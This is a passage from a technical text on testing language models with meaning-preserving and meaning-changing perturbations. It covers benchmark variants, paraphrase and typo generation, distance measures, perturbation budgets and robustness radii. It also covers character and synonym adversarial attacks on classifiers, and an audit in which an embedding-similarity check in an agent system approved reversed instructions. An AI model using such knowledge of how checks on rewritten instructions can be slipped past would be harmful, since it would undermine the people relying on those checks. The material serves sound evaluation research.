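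CheckList, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language models by their behaviour, includes two kinds of test that change the input. In an invariance test, the change should not affect the output. In a directional expectation test, the tester knows which way the output should or should not move. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the sentiment more positive. Google's sentiment service failed this kind of test 34.6% of the time in late 2019. Other directional tests require the label to change. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but not if England is replaced with Turkey in one of them.

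These tests don't need an answer key because they check the relation between two outputs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) traces the idea to metamorphic testing in software engineering. The drawback is that a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer both times.

*FLUKE* brought this approach to large language models. Otmakhova and colleagues had GPT-4o make 17 kinds of small edit, from typos to dialect, and people then checked whether the correct answer had changed. For sentiment, people labelled the edited texts without seeing the original labels, and the label changed in 53% of the texts with an added negation. A tester who assumed that negation always reverses the label, or never does, would have mislabelled about half of these texts.

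One of the mathematics problems describes a class of 12 boys and 12 girls, in which a third of the girls and a quarter of the boys are on the varsity team, and asks how many students are not on the team. The answer is 17, but changing "are on varsity" to "are not on varsity" makes it 7. The researchers kept the edited problem with its new answer. They rejected another edit, which changed some of the "blue birds" in a counting problem to "sprat birds", because nobody could tell whether those birds were blue.

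The *FLUKE* score, $U$, is the percentage of items on which the model's correctness changes:

$$U = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |m_i - o_i|,$$

where $o_i$ and $m_i$ are 1 if the model is right on the original and the edited item, and 0 if it is wrong. The table gives the scores for school mathematics problems and for IFEval, a test of following instructions. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Mathematics: negation | Mathematics: average of all edits | IFEval: negation | IFEval: average of all edits |
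|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 12.3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 15.0 | 2.7 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 18.0 | 5.5 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

Negation was the hardest edit for every model on both tests. Otmakhova and colleagues think the models were partly recalling the original mathematics problems, but $U$ can't be used to confirm this because it rises whether an edit makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. Each test has only about 100 items, so a difference of one or two points amounts to one or two questions.

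Ismailov and Asanova looked for the same error in code by swapping a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". They took a program's failure on the original tests as a sign that the model had responded to the change. Across six models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 54% of the programs failed those tests. The share that reflected the change is probably lower, since a broken program would also fail. Versions of the models built for step-by-step reasoning were no more likely to respond to the change.

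### How too wide a set rewards the wrong model

If a variant changes the correct answer but the tester keeps the original key, the tester marks a correct response wrong, as in the earlier example of four notebooks for €3. A model that overlooks the change and gives the original answer also gets credit for it.

In the notebook problem, a rule allowing any one-character edit would permit "Maya buys 4 notebooks at €2 each". The correct answer is then €12, but the answer key still has €8, so a model that does the sum fails the item and one that has memorised "8" passes. Developers who train models to score well on such a set are training them to ignore the price.

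Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this problem using images of handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They examined a model with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change within a stated limit could make it give a wrong label. The proof was correct, but changes within that limit could turn one digit into another. The team used a program to alter 100 images within the limit, then asked people what they saw. The model gave the original label for 96% of these images but agreed with people on only 63%. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. On the altered images that people had relabelled, an undefended model did better than any of the robust models the team compared.

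Tightening the limit only partly helps, because a limit tight enough to exclude a new digit in a price would also exclude most harmless rewordings. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as solving the task perfectly. If a measure always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could classify a new input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

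The same trade-off has appeared in text. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained RoBERTa, a small model of the BERT generation, to withstand synonym swaps on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Synonym attacks then succeeded 10% of the time instead of 31%. But attacks that swapped in an antonym, which usually changed the correct answer, succeeded 67% of the time instead of 56%. Training on both kinds of edit brought both rates below the ordinary model's, to about 28% for synonyms and 33% for antonyms. So the trade-off comes at least partly from training on only one kind of edit.

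A tester can score edits that preserve meaning separately from edits that change it. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses one measure for paraphrased image captions and others for captions that no longer fit the picture. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edits school mathematics problems in two ways. It changes one number so that the old answer is wrong, then measures how often the model still gives that answer. It also rewords the problems without changing any numbers and measures accuracy. A model that has memorised the original answer may do well on the reworded problems, but it will keep giving that answer when the number changes.

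## Producing the variants

After deciding what counts as the same, a tester must produce variants that meet that criterion. Some transformations, such as renaming the people in an arithmetic problem, follow a rule that keeps the correct answer the same, with exceptions the tester can list in advance. Others, such as paraphrasing, usually preserve the meaning but do not guarantee it, and different kinds tend to introduce different errors.

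### Character edits

Character edits are the easiest variants to program. The program in Moradi and Samwald's *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) picks a random word and inserts, deletes, repeats or swaps a letter, or replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, as in "Prime Monister". Tran's *perturber* has a more realistic version that also makes phonetic misspellings and leaves out spaces. It also offers edits that typing slips would not produce, such as dropping vowels ("hll" for "hello") or writing 3 for "e".

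These edits can change the meaning. Dropping the apostrophe turns "we're" into "were", and removing accents turns the Spanish "papá" (dad) into "papa" (potato). Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations for this reason.

### Replacing words

To replace a word, a program can look up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, or ask a language model for a word that fits. A common error is to choose a synonym for a different sense of the word. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "bank", which "financial institute" can replace when someone deposits money there but not when a boat is tied up on it. Using a more general word can also change the meaning. "My dog is sick" can often replace "My chihuahua is sick", but "I dislike dogs" can't replace "I dislike chihuahuas", because the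 speaker may love other dogs.

Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to compare original texts with variants that contained one to three edits. For character edits, repeated words and changes to the tense or number of a verb, people judged that 94% of the variants were understandable and kept the meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, added or removed negations and shuffled word order, only 39% of the variants made sense and still fitted the original label, 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. Negation is supposed to change the meaning, so 39% is not a fair score for synonyms alone, but a tester can't use this second group of edits without checking the results.

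### Rearranging sentences

A syntactic transformation keeps most of the words and changes the grammar. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) first used a parser, a program that finds the subject, verb and objects of a sentence. They then used rules to determine which of eight transformations could apply. For example, a sentence could go from active to passive only if it had a direct object, a subject other than "it" and a main verb other than "have". Llama-3.3-70B made the changes, such as turning a question that began "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea" into one in which the idea "was proposed by Abraham Maslow".

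Such rules can miss differences in meaning that depend on word order. "Every guest tried two dishes" allows each guest to have tried a different pair, whereas "Two dishes were tried by every guest" suggests that they all tried the same two.

Kostić and colleagues compared this method with synonym replacement on 23 models. For the synonyms, they told Llama-3.3-70B to keep the meaning and any specialist terms. On average, replacing words reduced performance more than changing the grammar on all three benchmarks.

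| Benchmark | Task | Average loss with new words | Average loss with new grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA | Free answers to clinical questions, scored out of 50 | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract grammar. The MMLU result only weakly supports this, because some of the new wordings damaged the questions. One of the published examples asks which approach expresses Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are established terms in psychology, and a student who knew them might well hesitate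 over the replacements. On SQuAD, where the instructions protected the wording of the correct answer, the two methods differed by only 0.7 points. The synonym method also rewrote whole items, while the syntactic method changed only the main clauses of sentences, so part of the gap may reflect how much text each one changed.

Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU but less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU pattern is partly due to the larger models' higher starting accuracy. With new words, Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.9 points from a starting accuracy of 26%, about the same as guessing, while GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from 86%. The ranking of the models hardly changed on MMLU but changed more on SQuAD, where GPT-4.1-Nano fell from eighth place to twelfth with new words.

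### Paraphrases written by language models

A language model can change the words and the grammar together. The tester prompts it for paraphrases, and the details of the prompt affect the paraphrases it produces. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, told the model to avoid negations and to complete any sentence fragments.

A free paraphrase can change the meaning anywhere in the text, often by making a claim slightly stronger, weaker or more specific. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, told a model to reword 80 passages and keep every claim and qualification. A review of 24 of the rewrites found possible unintended changes of meaning in 20.

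A paraphrase can also make a question easier by including part of the solution. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) checked 400 model-written paraphrases, two for each of 200 questions. One paraphrase replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", which removes a subtraction. This variant keeps the correct answer and all the necessary information, so it meets the usual criterion for a benchmark, but it is easier. The paraphrases were also less varied than their number suggests, because the model produced the same paraphrase twice for 138 of the 200 questions. It returned eight mathematics questions unchanged, so consistent answers to those are not evidence of robustness.

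This kind of help is one reason why model-written paraphrases may be easier than the originals. Romanou and colleagues suspected that paraphrasing also replaces unusual phrasing with more uniform language, and they add that the model under test may do better on text written by a model. The prompt can add to the effect. Lunardi and colleagues, for example, asked for no negations or fragments, both of which can cause misreadings and are common in real users' writing. Tidy paraphrases are the easiest kind of rewording, so a test that uses only them may overstate a model's robustness.

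Paraphrasing can also make questions harder, for instance by removing a wording that the model saw in training. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that model-written paraphrases lowered the accuracy of two small models by 6 to 10 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. In both this study and that of Faghih and colleagues, paraphrasing changed some of the models' answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Adding paraphrases written by people, or by a model from another family, would help a tester see how much of the result comes from one paraphraser's style.

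Another way to paraphrase a question is to translate it into a second language and back, which is called round-trip translation. "How much change does she get?" might return from German as "How much money does she get back?" This can lose distinctions that the second language doesn't make. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so "Maya told her brother that she had won" may come back as "Maya told her brother that he had won". Tran's library lets the tester choose the second language, and Tran notes that a language more distant from the original produces a bigger change.

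### Layout, padding and added context

Layout transformations keep the words the same. They double some of the spaces, break lines at a fixed width, turn numbered lists into bullets or put the text in a code block. Padding adds characters, such as five quotation marks, at both ends of the text. Very small changes can affect a model's answer. In one of Tran's examples, extra space in "Which of these objects is opaque?" changed the answer from a brick wall to stained glass windows.

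Formatting changes preserve the meaning of an input unless the formatting carries part of that meaning. Indentation affects what a Python program does, and the position of a number in a plain-text table shows which column it belongs to. Quotation marks or a code block can also suggest that the text is material to discuss rather than a question to answer.

Added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal, goes in front of the unchanged original. Singh and colleagues added the sentence "The neighbor's dog barked seven times that afternoon" to every question. This is irrelevant to nearly all questions, but it would interfere with a problem that counts a neighbour's dogs or their barks. Personas are riskier, as in the earlier example of the nurse who asks about medication.

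### Changes that follow a rule

For some changes, a tester can tell from a rule that the correct answer will stay the same. Every such rule has exceptions, but the tester can look for them before running the test.

| Transformation | What the rule guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering answer options | The correct option is still correct, under its new letter | An option reads "all of the above" or "both A and B" |
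| Renaming people in an arithmetic problem | The quantities and the relations between them stay the same | The name carries information, or someone else in the problem already has the new name |
| Writing "60%" as "60 percent" | The quantity stays the same | The task is about the notation, such as counting characters or copying text exactly |
| Renaming variables in code | The program performs the same computation | The program inspects its own variable names |
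| Restructuring code | The program gives the same output | A step that moved had a side effect, such as changing a value that another step uses |
| Reordering the properties of a JSON schema | The same documents satisfy the schema | A system makes the model write the properties in the order listed |

When a tester reorders the options in a multiple-choice question, "all of the above" makes no sense as the first option, so the tester can keep it last or change it to "all of these". "Both A and B" needs new letters whenever the options it refers to move. In an arithmetic problem that asks how many sweets the girls get, replacing Maya with Tom changes the number of girls. If the problem already has a Priya, replacing Maya with Priya turns two people into one.

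#### Names and numbers

*Fragile Reasoning* reports how changing the names or number formats in problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, affects models' answers. Of its 677 pairs of original and variant problems, 341 change the names and 336 change the number format, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". A flip here means the model got the original right and the variant wrong. The table gives flips as a share of all pairs.

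| Model | New names | New number formats | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These effects are surprisingly large for such slight changes. To flip on 63.1% of the number-format pairs, Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63% of the originals and at most 37% of the variants. The grader may partly explain them. If a model that reads "5 dollars" also answers "8 dollars", a grader that expects a bare number could mark it wrong. The figures also leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so they overstate the net loss of accuracy. All three models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Recent large models probably do much better, as GPT-5 did on the mathematics problems in *FLUKE*, which were edited differently.

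The study also examined 60 flips in each model. It replaced the model's internal values for the variant with those for the original, one layer at a time, at the positions where the two texts differed. This corrected 43 of the 60 flips in Llama-3-8B, three in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The same small change of wording therefore seems to cause errors in different ways in different models.

#### Code

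With code, a tester can check equivalence by running the program. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave models short Python programs and asked what each would output for a given input. They restructured the programs by swapping operands (`a < b` becomes `b > a`), exchanging blocks of code, converting between `for` and `while` loops, and adding code that has no effect. In a separate test, they renamed the variables. They ran the changed programs on the original input to confirm that the output was the same. This doesn't prove that two programs agree on every input, but each question was about only one input.

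GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since succeeded by newer models, each got 99.24% of the original questions right. After restructuring, GPT-5.2 fell to 76.40% and Gemini 3 Pro to 95.79%. After renaming, GPT-5.2 scored 75.75% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.37%.

In the same study, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell from 99% to 76% when Spiess and colleagues kept the programs and inputs the same but changed the prompt to ask the model to track types and consider errors. Only a small part of this fall came from wrongly predicting that a program would crash. This makes it doubtful that GPT-5.2's problem was with restructured code in particular. About 76% may be its normal accuracy in this set-up, and the 99% may depend on the exact text of the benchmark. Memorisation would produce that pattern, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

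The choice of new variable names affects what a renaming test measures. Spiess and colleagues took theirs from popular Python projects, so the names were familiar but usually irrelevant to the program. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes three other methods: a name suggested by a language model, the name "VAR_0", and a random string of letters and digits. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a test of automatic program repair, uses only natural-looking names, so that a failure is less likely to come from the oddness of the code. None of these choices normally affects the computation, but changing `total_price` to `VAR_0` removes a hint that a human programmer would also use. Renaming can change the program's behavior if the code uses its variable names as data. In Python, a function that returns `locals()`, a record of its variables and their values, gives a different result after renaming.

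Replacing names with neutral ones can help a model if the original names were misleading. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) studies models that write statements about how a piece of hardware should behave, based on its code. Neutral names raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points, but the model also got 19.5% of its previously correct behaviours wrong. Redundant parentheses, which don't change the logic, caused more of these errors. With them, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite got 27.0% of its previously correct behaviours wrong, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got 21.8% wrong.

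#### JSON schemas

A JSON schema specifies the properties that a piece of structured data may or must have. Developers use schemas to make a model answer in a fixed format. Reordering the properties does not change which answers are valid, but Tran points out that systems that enforce a schema make the model write the properties in the order listed. If "answer" comes before "reasoning", the model has to answer before it can work through the problem. A lower score with that order is not necessarily a sign of fragility, because the model has been given a different task.

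### A shared catalogue

Two studies of "typos" may use quite different edits, which makes their results hard to compare. Tran built *perturber*, released in October 2026, to give testers common definitions. Its 68 transformations fall into 11 families, one of which returns the text unchanged as a control. Each call applies exactly one transformation. The same text, settings and random seed always give the same variant, unless the transformation relies on a language model.

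Tran also measured how well the transformations keep the meaning, using Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the original and the variant in each of 313 pairs meant the same. The share of pairs that passed was 1.00 for formatting and padding and 0.74 for word-level edits. The average was 0.67 across all the transformations that Tran considers suitable for robustness tests and 0.15 across those that deliberately change the content.

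The library of meaning-preserving changes averaged only 0.67, but Tran argues that the low scores are mostly "low by design". Character edits deliberately change how the text looks, but a reader can still recover the meaning. Added context puts a persona or an emotion before the question, so the judge can reasonably treat the result as a different message. JSON schemas scored low because the test included very few of them and the judge counted structural changes as changes in meaning. Tran also argues that the low scores show the judge can tell good variants from bad ones.

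These explanations are hard to reconcile. If readers can still understand a message with character edits that the judge rejects, the judge is wrong, and its rejection isn't evidence of good judgement. The judge is a language model, so look-alike letters and missing vowels may confuse it just as they confuse the models under test. If the judge is right about added context, that family of transformations doesn't preserve the meaning of the message. No score could count against a transformation if a high score confirms that it works and a low score is expected from the design.

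The high scores should also be read with caution. The judge passed a variant of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". The test used only six original texts and fewer than five pairs per transformation on average. Tran acknowledges the small sample and says that the scores describe how the library behaves but don't guarantee it. The gap between 0.67 and 0.15 shows that the judge separates the two groups on average, but a tester can't infer from it whether a particular transformation is safe.

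The question the judge is asked also matters. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 check whether each variant kept the same correct answer and lost nothing necessary. They tested the four word-level changes they thought most likely to do harm: typos, missing small words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 found damage in only five of 2,400 variants, a pass rate of 99.8%, compared with Tran's 0.74 for word-level edits. The five failures involved crucial words or symbols, such as a split in "greater than". The judges and texts were different, but some of the gap probably comes from asking about the answer instead of the meaning. The 99.8% may be too high, since GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on only 94% of the pairs both judged. Because GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most of the disagreements were probably over variants that people thought were damaged.

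### Combining transformations

Real messages often contain several changes at once. A tester can imitate this by applying one transformation to the output of another, but the order can change the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then removing the space gives "HelloWorld", while removing the space first gives "Helloworld".

The order of the transformations can also affect whether the meaning is preserved. For example, adding a thousands separator to "1000" gives "1,000", and putting spaces around punctuation could then give "1 , 000", which looks like two numbers. In the opposite order, the number has no comma when the spaces are added, so the result is "1,000".

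Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions and tested Qwen3-8B on them. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by as much as 45%, far more than any single change did, and the effect of a pair could differ considerably depending on the order of the changes. The check of meaning described above covered single changes, so some of the loss could come from questions that became unreadable after two. Extra changes don't always do so much more harm. In Moradi and Samwald's experiments, BERT's score for sorting questions into types fell by 15.8 points with one character edit and by 18.3 with up to four. With word-level edits, the loss grew from 8.8 to 13.8 points.

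Damage to the meaning accumulates as well. If each of four changes keeps the meaning 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four keep it only 81% of the time. A chain of changes can alter the meaning even when every step seems acceptable. Replacing "superb" with "great", "great" with "good", "good" with "decent" and "decent" with "passable" turns high praise into faint praise. So a tester should compare the final variant with the original, not just each version with the one before.

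Repeated paraphrasing by a model seems to drift less than such a chain. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the similarity between a text and its successive paraphrases dropped at the first step but stayed fairly steady after that for most models. A paraphrase can still get a high similarity score when a change to one important word has altered the meaning.

Later changes can make an earlier one harder to notice. Kaliutau made small edits that altered a claim, such as changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", and had four models judge whether the passage still meant the same. A model then reworded the rest of each passage but kept the altered sentence word for word, and the four judges assessed the new version. The share of altered passages they wrongly approved rose by 23 to 60 percentage points, depending on the judge, even though the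 rewording had probably introduced further changes of meaning that should have made approval less likely. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, rejected a change from "often" to "always" when the rest of the passage was untouched, but approved it in the reworded passage and described it as minor. Telling the judges to check specific points, including certainty, frequency and scope, cut wrong approvals by 24 to 76 percentage points, although one judge still approved 19 of the 80 altered passages.

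## Setting distances and limits on change

A tester who allows typos has to limit how many, because enough of them make any question unreadable. Setting such a limit requires a measure of how far a variant is from its original, and testers use several. The examples below use these measures to compare an instruction from a medicine label, "Take the tablet with food", with a variant that reverses it, "Take the tablet without food".

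### Distances between two texts

The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Adding three letters turns "with" into "without", so the distance here is 3. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, define it one character at a time. Write $s_1$ for the first character of a text $s$, $s_{2:}$ for the rest and $|s|$ for its length. Then

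$$d(s,t)=\begin{cases}|s| & \text{if } t \text{ is empty}\\ |t| & \text{if } s \text{ is empty}\\ d(s_{2:},t_{2:}) & \text{if } s_1=t_1\\ 1+\min\{d(s_{2:},t),\ d(s,t_{2:}),\ d(s_{2:},t_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The three terms in the minimum stand for deleting, inserting and replacing a character. "Helo" and "Hallo" are both at distance 1 from "Hello", and "Haloo" is at distance 2. Typing "from" for "form" also counts as 2, although the typist made only one slip.

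A tester can also count the words that differ. Between the two instructions, one word in five (20%) differs. According to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), some limits use the Hamming distance, which counts only replacements, and others use a Levenshtein distance over words or tokens, which also counts insertions and deletions. The Hamming distance compares texts position by position, so it can't be used on a variant with an extra word.

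Overlap measures count shared n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or characters. The original has four two-word runs: "take the", "the tablet", "tablet with" and "with food". The variant keeps two of them, an overlap of 50%. Morris and colleagues list BLEU, METEOR and chrF, which are better known as machine translation scores, among the overlap measures that can serve as limits.

Cosine similarity compares embeddings, which are vectors for words or whole texts. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

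$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest embedding just counts how often each word occurs. The two instructions have five words each and share four, so their cosine is $4/(\sqrt5\times\sqrt5)=0.8$.

Learned embeddings can give opposites similar vectors, as with "good" and "bad" earlier. Suppose "with" has the vector (4, 3) and "without" has (3, 4). Their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the vectors of the other four words add up to (8, 6), the sentence vectors are (12, 9) and (11, 10), and the cosine rises to 0.996. These vectors are invented, and real ones have hundreds of entries, but the example shows how the words that stay the same can reduce the changed word's effect on the cosine.

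Finally, a language model can estimate how probable each text is, and a limit can be set on the drop in log-likelihood, $\log P(x)-\log P(x')$. Suppose that after "Take the tablet" a model gives "with food" a probability of 2% and "without food" 0.4%. The drop is $\ln 5$, or about 1.6. Jia and colleagues accepted a substitute word if the drop was at most 5, measured over the word and the six words on either side. With natural logarithms, that admits wording up to about 150 times less probable than the original, so "without" would pass easily. Such a limit removes nonsense but can admit fluent text that contradicts the original.

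### Why a short distance does not keep the meaning

"Swallow your pill while eating" gives the same advice as the original, "Take the tablet with food", but shares no words with it. The table compares both variants with the original.

| Measure | "Take the tablet without food" | "Swallow your pill while eating" |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance in characters | 3 | 24 |
| Words replaced | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
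| Two-word runs kept | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Cosine of word counts | 0.8 | 0 |

By every measure here, the reversed instruction is much closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase is, so any limit loose enough to allow the paraphrase would also allow the reversal.

Learned sentence embeddings can also miss changes of meaning, even though they are meant to represent content. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check in a working system of AI agents. The check compared an instruction with a rewritten version and raised an alarm if the cosine of their embeddings fell below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning that Frias tried, none of which scored below 0.83. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The check also raised no alarm for the 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved every rewrite tested.

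*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example using a long sentence about research grants. A version that differed by two words but stayed affirmative had a cosine of 0.96 with the original, while a version with "not" added had 0.98. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), FastText, an older kind of embedding, placed negated sentences closer to the original than sentences with small surface errors. Negations were also harder to detect in longer sentences, as expected from the sum above.

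People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but rephrase it by changing nearly all of them, so comparing ordinary reversals with paraphrases mostly measures shared wording. For this reason, Frias does not conclude that embeddings are blind to meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words, the best two of nine embedding set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity 79% to 90% of the time. But the best similarity cut-off moved by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how much wording the pair shared, so no single cut-off suited all pairs. The experiment had only ten pairs of each kind per task.

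Tran compared two of these distances with the verdicts of a model that judged whether a variant kept the meaning. The rank correlation with the verdicts was 0.57 for the cosine of embeddings and −0.37 for edit distance. Tran calls edit distance "nearly orthogonal" to the verdict, but this overstates their independence, because variants with larger edits tended to fail the model's check more often. Still, the correlation is too weak for a limit on edits to replace a check of meaning.

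### What a perturbation budget allows

The perturbation budget $k$ is the largest distance that the tester permits. It cuts the perturbation set down to

$$B_k(x)=\{x'\in B(x) : d(x,x')\le k\}.$$

Take a question of ten words, each with five permitted substitutes, and let $d$ be the number of words replaced. There are $\binom{10}{j}$ ways to choose $j$ words and $5^j$ ways to replace them, so the set contains

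$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{10}{j}5^j$$

texts. With at most two changes, this is 1 + 50 + 1,125 = 1,176, counting the original.

| Words that may change | Texts in the set |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,176 |
| 3 | 16,176 |
| 5 | 934,926 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 |

The last figure is $6^{10}$, because each word can stay the same or take any of five other forms. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that with a fixed budget, the number of texts grows only as a power of the length, so a tester can in principle try them all. Without a budget, the number grows exponentially. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used had a median of $10^{31}$ variants.

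The number of texts within a character budget also grows quickly as the budget increases. If edits to "take the tablet with food" may use only lower-case letters and spaces, 1,352 texts lie within one edit of it, counting the original. One of them is "fake the tablet with food". Hundreds of thousands lie within two edits.

A limit on the number of characters changed favours different variants than a limit on the number of words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked a BERT model that sorted news stories by topic. In successful attacks, their character-editing program, Charmer, changed an average of 3.7 characters, while TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program described earlier, changed an average of 53. A ten-character limit would therefore exclude the typical TextFooler variant, even if it replaced only a few words.

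The kinds of edit allowed can matter even more than the number of edits. Some systems try to correct typos before the text reaches the model. In experiments by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, an attack against such a defence had a success rate of 0.96% when it followed strict rules about permitted edits. When they relaxed one rule, the rate rose to 98.09%. A report that a model is "robust to small typos" is therefore incomplete unless it also states which edits were allowed.

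*Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes a character budget with three settings: how likely each position is to change, what share of the characters changes, and which replacements are allowed for each character. Using a share makes the limit grow with the length of the text. At 10%, rounded down, the tablet instruction may have two changed characters and a 2,000-character review may have 200. But a share can allow too much change in a long text. In a 200-word review, changing 10% of the words means changing 20, which is enough to turn praise into criticism.

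Some testers set a rate instead of a limit. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* draws the number of typos at random, so the chosen rate fixes only the expected number. With 40 words and a 5% chance of a typo in each, the average is two, but about 13% of variants have none and about 5% have five or more. This works for estimating an average but not for finding a worst case, because a variant can have any number of typos up to 40.

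Testers also need to distinguish the perturbation budget from the search budget, which is the number of queries they may make while looking for a failure. A tester who tries 100 of the 1,176 texts above has covered less than 9% of them, but the claim being tested is still about all 1,176.

### The robustness radius

Instead of fixing a budget and asking whether the model is robust, a tester can ask how large the budget may get before the model fails. The robustness radius of an item is the largest budget at which the model is correct on everything in the set:

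$$R(x)=\max\Big\{k : \min_{x'\in B_k(x)}c(x')=1\Big\}.$$

If a model answers the ten-word question correctly in its original wording and in all 50 one-word variants, but fails on at least one of the 1,125 two-word variants, the question's radius for that model is 1. An item that the model gets wrong in the original wording has no radius.

If the model fails on even one variant with three changed words, the radius is at most 2. To show that the radius is at least 2, the tester has to check every variant with up to two changes or prove that none of them causes a failure. Yang and colleagues used attacks to find upper bounds on the radius and exhaustive checks to find lower bounds.

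Robust accuracy at budget $k$ is the share of items whose radius is at least $k$. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained a small classifier of news stories for which they could prove a minimum radius. They proved a radius of at least one character for 38.80% of stories and at least two for 13.93%. The true shares may be higher, since failing to find a proof doesn't mean that a bad variant exists.

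One failing variant among millions is enough to determine the radius, so a small radius is weak evidence of how common failures are. When Yang and colleagues attacked BERT on film reviews, they succeeded more than 89.7% of the time, changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for more than 90% of reviews, the model withstood random word changes with a probability above 0.9. An attacker would care about the first result and an ordinary user about the second. The radius also depends on how distance is measured and which substitutes are allowed, so a radius of 2 characters can't be compared with a radius of 2 words.

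### Why the set should be fixed in advance

Some programs decide which substitutes to allow based on the text after earlier changes, so the set of texts they can produce depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a program may swap any word for a synonym if the result sounds natural. Starting from "She broke the record", it may change "record" to "disc", and then "broke" to "snapped", which gives "She snapped the disc". If it tries "broke" first, it may reject "She snapped the record" as unnatural and never produce "She snapped the disc". To find out whether a text belongs to the set, a tester would have to look for a sequence of permitted changes that produces it.

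Jia and colleagues call this a "hard-to-define attack surface". They also object that an earlier method could replace the same word repeatedly, so that its meaning drifted. Measuring each version's distance from the original text gives some protection against this drift. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that Levenshtein distance is a metric. In a metric, the distance between two texts is never greater than the sum of the steps between them, so ten single-character edits can't take a text more than ten away from the original. A rule that only compares each version with the previous one doesn't limit the number of steps, so it doesn't limit the total change.

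Jia and colleagues tested how far such steps can go by linking each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to at most eight near neighbours, then following the links. Although they used word vectors designed to keep opposites apart, 19,122 words ended up in one connected group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Their remedy is to work out a list $S_i$ of permitted words for each position $i$ from the original text alone, with the original word on the list. The perturbation set is every combination of one word from each list:

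$$B(x)=S_1\times S_2\times\cdots\times S_L,$$

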